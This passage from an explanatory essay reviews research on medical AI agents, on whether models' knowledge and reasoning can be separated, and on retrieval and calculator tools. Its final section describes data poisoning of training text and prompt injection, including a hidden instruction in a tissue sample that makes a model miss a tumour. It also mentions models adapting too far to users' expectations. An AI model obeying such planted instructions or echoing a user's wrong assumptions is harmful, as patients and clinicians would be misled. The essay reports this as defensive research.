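MIRA still made errors. Except in pneumonia, its choice of antibiotics did not always follow the guidelines. A physician who checked 468 of its prescriptions found that 15 had the wrong route of administration, such as by mouth instead of into a vein. Ferber and colleagues suggest that looking up current medical sources, as Google's medical agent AMIE already does, could close some of the remaining gaps.

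Liévin, Palepu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management*, tested AMIE with and without access to drug reference works. Access raised its accuracy from 52.8% to 73.8% on easier questions about medicines, and from 50.6% to 57.9% on harder ones. The test somewhat favours retrieval, because the researchers selected questions that Google's model Gemini had initially needed the drug label to answer. But primary care physicians also improved with the labels, from about 47% to 67% on the easier questions. Looking up drug details seems to help both physicians and models, and an agent that prescribes as freely as MIRA would probably benefit from it.

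### How Kather and Truhn described agents in 2026

Three months before the MIRA paper, *Large language models in healthcare* (Truhn and Kather, March 2026) described LLMs as "evolving from information retrieval tools towards agentic systems". In a post about a review Truhn had led on cancer agents, Kather similarly wrote that models had gone from chatbots to agents that can "plan, reason, and actually do things" (OncoDaily, *Jakob Nikolas Kather*). He listed validation, regulation, workflow integration and automation bias (people's tendency to trust a machine's suggestions too readily) as unsolved problems. He added that the field was moving so fast that parts of the review were already outdated.

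In his post on MIRA, in OncoDaily's *Jorge Reis-Filho*, Kather said the most important advance was being able to compare humans with AI over "the whole decision pathway, not just the end result". Reis-Filho, the letter's second author, agreed in his comment on the post and described clinical medicine as a sequence of decisions under uncertainty. Neither discussed where MIRA's medical knowledge came from, which had been the letter's main concern, and the MIRA paper does not cite the letter. Kather said the next steps were clinical trials and use in hospitals, which would first have to fix their computer infrastructure and make sure they kept access to the underlying models.

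Kather did not want agents to replace doctors. In Silicon Saxony's *EKFZ and TU Dresden* (2026), he compared them to an aeroplane's autopilot, because agents can take over routine tasks while medical staff remain responsible. MIRA's work is harder for doctors to check than the 2025 agent's, because they can see the test results behind MIRA's prescriptions but have to find the relevant guideline themselves.

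## Can a model's reasoning be separated from what it has memorised?

A model's reasoning cannot be completely separated from what it has memorised. A model with no medical knowledge could not choose what to look up, assess the quality of a source or apply it to a patient. MIRA, for example, used the CURB-65 score without instructions to do so. A library of guidelines would have let it check the thresholds, but it would still have had to identify pneumonia as a possible diagnosis before it could search for the right page.

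Doctors need this kind of knowledge too. According to *AgentMD*, which describes a system for applying clinical calculators, clinicians must know these tools well to recognise when and how to use them. *MedMCP-Calc* (2026) points out that they also have to reconsider which calculators are appropriate as a case develops.

Supplying the rule doesn't remove the problem. *MedCalc-Bench*, a test of medical calculation, divides the task into knowing the rule, finding the relevant values in the patient's notes and doing the arithmetic. Suppose the software supplies the CURB-65 rule, which counts urea as raised above 7 mmol/L. The notes on an invented 60-year-old with no other risk factors read "couldn't tell us what day it was" and "BUN 25 mg/dL". BUN is blood urea nitrogen, the usual American way of reporting urea, and multiplying it by 0.357 gives the urea level in the rule's units:

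25 × 0.357 ≈ 8.9 mmol/L

The patient therefore scores 2, for confusion and raised urea. Even when given the correct rule, a model that connected neither disorientation with confusion nor BUN with urea would give a score of 0 and might recommend sending the patient home.

Developers who want to improve a model's medical reasoning often start by adding medical knowledge. *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Ren, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes further training on medical text as a "knowledge-rich substrate" for the reasoning that later training develops.

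This objection doesn't defeat the letter's proposal if the proposal is about what an answer should be based on, rather than what a model should contain. This is an interpretation, but it fits the title, which is about how people should use models. A model may then use anything it has memorised to work out that CURB-65 is relevant and to understand the notes, as long as the thresholds come from a document the doctor can open. Doctors do much the same when they look up the dose of a drug they have already decided to prescribe.

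But the doctor can then check only what the model looked up. If a model misses the possibility that the ileus patient's bowel might be blocked, it could cite an accurate passage on metoclopramide doses and still give dangerous advice. It therefore matters how well models do the work that no source covers, such as deciding what to look up.

### Sorting the questions

Thapa, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Knowledge and Reasoning in Medical Large Language Models*, tried to measure models' knowledge and reasoning separately. They started with exam questions that experts had labelled as mainly testing one or the other, and trained PubMedBERT, a small language model for biomedical text, to predict the labels. Its labels matched the experts' on 81% of 100 new questions. A medical expert's labels for the same questions matched on 79%, so people also find the two kinds of question hard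 to tell apart. A program that used only the number of words in each question matched on 72%, because reasoning questions tend to be longer.

PubMedBERT classified only 32.8% of the questions in 11 common biomedical benchmarks as mainly testing reasoning. Thapa and colleagues then compared models on the two groups:

| Model | Knowledge questions | Reasoning questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.4% | 36.0% |
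| HuatuoGPT-o1-8B (medical) | 56.9% | 44.8% |
| QwQ-32B | 68.2% | 53.6% |
| GPT-4o | 73.0% | 58.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 75.3% | 64.3% |
| o4-mini | 77.0% | 68.9% |

Every model did worse on reasoning than on recall, but the two scores rise together, and no model in the table combines strong reasoning with weak recall. This doesn't prove that one ability depends on the other, since a larger or better-trained model might improve at both for separate reasons.

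The training experiments are more informative because they changed one thing at a time. Thapa and colleagues further trained a version of Llama, which they had already trained on medical questions, on 7,627 difficult reasoning questions. When the model learned by imitating worked solutions, its reasoning score rose from 47.1% to 49.1% and its knowledge score stayed at 60.5%. When it learned by reinforcement, which rewards a model for reaching the right answer, its knowledge score rose by 3.1 points and its reasoning score by only 1.9. Reinforcement on difficult knowledge questions had almost the same effect. Imitation therefore separated the two abilities slightly and reinforcement hardly at all, although differences of two points are close to the margin of error.

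Reasoning is hard to separate from memorised knowledge partly because reasoning questions test both. In one of the examples, a mechanic becomes short of breath while repairing a neighbour's tractor. He is pale, sweating and wheezing, with contracted pupils. The findings suggest poisoning by an organophosphate pesticide, for which the usual first drug is atropine. A model that had never learned what these pesticides do to the pupils could hardly work out the answer, and a wrong answer wouldn't show whether it lacked the fact or failed to make the connection. Thapa and colleagues accept this, and say they wanted a practical division of the questions, not a perfect one. The definitions also overlap. *Didactic knowledge or Clinical Cases?* (2026) includes applying medical knowledge correctly in "knowledge recall".

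Thapa and colleagues favour a division of labour much like the letter's. They argue that retrieval and reference works can support a model's facts, but that reasoning "cannot be easily offloaded to retrieval systems". One of their results complicates this, because giving Llama-3.1-8B two similar questions with worked solutions raised its reasoning score from 36.0% to 43.5%, while telling it to think step by step raised it to 40.7%. A supplied source can evidently help with reasoning as well as facts, at least when it contains someone else's reasoning.

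Scores also measure reasoning only indirectly. Sim and Chen (2025), in *Critique of impure reason*, define reasoning as "the process of drawing conclusions based on available information" and object that most research on medical LLMs measures only the conclusions. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, studied the process itself. An LLM passes text through a stack of layers, and earlier research had linked the lower and middle layers to stored facts and the upper ones to some kinds of multi-step calculation. Wang and colleagues found that knowledge-centred and reasoning-centred tasks produced systematically different patterns of activity. They place tasks on a continuum, because most require both knowledge and reasoning, and do not conclude that the two are strictly separate.

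### Is recall still the weak point?

Newer models can answer questions about clinical guidelines but often fail to apply them. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, tested ten systems on Chinese-language material at three levels. Every system correctly answered at least 311 of 319 multiple-choice questions about what guidelines recommend. The systems earned 29% to 66% of the available points on written cases that stated the clinical question and gave the necessary facts, and 18% to 45% on real laboratory reports, where they had to identify the problem themselves.

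In the laboratory cases, the systems earned on average 77% of the points for picking out the relevant findings, but only 16% for the final recommendation. They did better at applying rules (37%) than at stating the right rule and naming a source for it (17%). Some answers may have used a rule correctly without saying where it came from, which would frustrate a doctor trying to check the advice.

Zhao and colleagues warn that the levels differ in format as well as difficulty, and format can greatly affect scores. Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, gave 14 models medical exam questions with and without the answer choices. Average accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9% when the models had to produce the answers themselves. A near-perfect multiple-choice score therefore shows that a model can recognise the right recommendation, which is easier than recalling it without a list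 of options, as it would have to on a ward.

Nananukul and Kejriwal also checked whether the models had memorised the exams. They showed each model only the answer choices and asked it to reconstruct the question. The strongest models could do this for about one question in four, but they answered the other questions just as accurately. Memorising the exam questions therefore doesn't seem to explain most of their success.

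Their results also suggest that recalling facts isn't always easier than reasoning. The best score was 83.8% on MedMCQA, which mostly asks for single facts, and 94.7% on the patient cases of the US licensing exam. Thapa and colleagues found the opposite pattern. The questions come from different countries' exams, so the facts in one may be more obscure. The usual order held in dentistry, where models in *GlobalDentBench* (2026) averaged 74% on recall, 56% on routine clinical reasoning and 36% on cases that depended on the individual patient.

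In *Agentic systems for breast cancer treatment recommendations*, de Almeida, Borges and colleagues (2026) tested five models on 72 real cases from a clinic in Brazil. Access to web and literature search didn't help consistently, which suggests that recall wasn't the main weakness. Some models did better with search, others gained little, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the oldest of the five, got worse in some set-ups. The best system used Claude Opus 4.8, with several agents searching and another checking facts, and scored 0.594 out of 1.

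An oncologist then checked every claim in ten answers from a similar system built on Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found 75 errors:

| Type of error | Number |
|---|---|
| Wrong or missing recommendation | 27 |
| Wrong or incomplete justification | 22 |
| Real source that did not support the claim | 12 |
| Overconfident statement | 8 |
| Outdated claim | 4 |
| Invented reference | 2 |

The last two rows show the faults most often blamed on a model's memory, and they account for only six of the 75 errors. Most of the others concerned what to recommend and why. This suggests that judgement is now the larger problem for systems that can search. However, some wrong recommendations may have come from missing knowledge, and nobody counted the errors in answers written without search. The scores also need some caution, because Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote the marking criteria and was one of the models tested.

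The oncologist spent an average of an hour and 35 minutes on each answer. This is a difficulty for the letter's argument, since the main advantage of supplied sources is that a doctor can check them. De Almeida and colleagues suggest that busy clinicians might prefer to search trusted sources themselves.

More elaborate agents are not an obvious solution. In *Benchmarking large language model-based agent systems for clinical decision tasks* (2026), agents performed modestly better but used more than ten times as much text and took more than twice as long. Their built-in safeguards caught 89.9% of hallucinations, yet hallucinations remained common.

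### When memory and the source disagree

A model given the right evidence may still answer from what it has memorised. Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *scHilda*, studied this in cell annotation, the task of identifying a group of cells from the genes active in them. Their system gave a model evidence from a large biological database and asked it to name the cell type. They tested three sets of instructions. In the first, they told the model to base its answer on the database. In the second, they told it to trust its expert judgement when there was a conflict. The third was neutral and described the database as useful but fallible.

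The neutral version was markedly more accurate than both of the others. When Li and colleagues told the model to trust itself, it misidentified a group of natural killer cells, a type of immune cell. The database contained evidence for the correct answer and none for the alternatives, but the model treated that evidence as weak and chose a different cell type because of a single gene.

Requiring the model to follow the database caused the opposite mistake. The model recognised the genes of an early form of B cell, another immune cell, but gave a vaguer answer because the database had evidence only for B cells in general. Adding two respected collections of marker genes also made the results worse. In one case they contained four links to the wrong cell type and only two to the right one, and the model chose the type with more links.

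The result counts against a strict version of the letter's proposal, in which a model would rely only on what people give it. Gaps in its sources would then also limit its answers. Stored knowledge allowed this model to detect a gap, as it had allowed GPT-4 to correct the false statement about microsatellite instability in the group's 2023 test. However, the result comes from cell annotation and may not apply to patient care, and the model's written explanations may not reflect what drove its answers.

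The evidence on calculators supports the proposal much more strongly. Goodell and colleagues (2025) tested agents on clinical calculations, and Ahn (2026) reports the results in *Are artificial intelligence (AI) agents ready for medicine and biomedical research?*. Calculators built for the specific task cut wrong answers from 88% to 16% for agents using Llama, and from 64% to 4.8% for agents using GPT models. These calculators also worked better than retrieval alone or letting the model run code.

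The three steps in *MedCalc-Bench* suggest why. Retrieval can supply the rule, but the model still has to do the arithmetic. A code tool does the arithmetic, but the model still has to remember the rule. A dedicated calculator handles both, so the model only has to choose the right calculator and enter the right values. A calculator's result is also less open to dispute than a database entry that only favours one cell type over another.

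However, the calculator itself has to be right. The AgentMD system automatically extracts risk calculators from published papers, and Ahn reports that their computing logic is 87.6% accurate. An agent would apply a faulty calculator to every patient it seemed to fit.

### Poisoned training data and hidden instructions

Someone could also corrupt a model's memorised knowledge or the text it is given on purpose. Data poisoning means planting false or harmful material in the text a model learns from. NYU Langone, a New York medical centre, describes a *Nature Medicine* study in which replacing as little as 0.001% of the training data with misinformation significantly raised the risk of medical harm. Prompt injection corrupts the text supplied to the model when it is used.

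Kather's group covers both in *Safety and security of large language models in healthcare*, a 2026 review in *Nature* with Clusmann as first author and Kather as senior author. *Large Language Models in Medicine*, a summary from the group's research centre in Dresden, EKFZ for Digital Health, gives the example of a hidden instruction that makes a model miss a tumour plainly visible in a tissue sample. Asking the model to work from the sample instead of from memory would not prevent this, because the hidden instruction arrives with the sample.

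Supplied documents are still easier to protect, since a hospital controls its own guideline collection but usually can't inspect a commercial model's training data. That protection weakens when an agent can search the open web, as the group's oncology agent could.

Supplied text can also mislead a model without any attacker. The review warns that models may adapt too much to what users expect and so reinforce a mistaken assumption. Thapa and colleagues measured a related weakness by starting a model's answer with a wrong guess and an expression of doubt, then letting the model continue. Llama-3.1-8B's score fell from 44.4% to 29.3%, with the larger loss on reasoning questions, while o4-mini's score fell only from 74.4% to 74.3%. Stronger models may therefore be much better at recovering from an accidental mistake in their input, though that doesn't show they would resist a deliberate attack.
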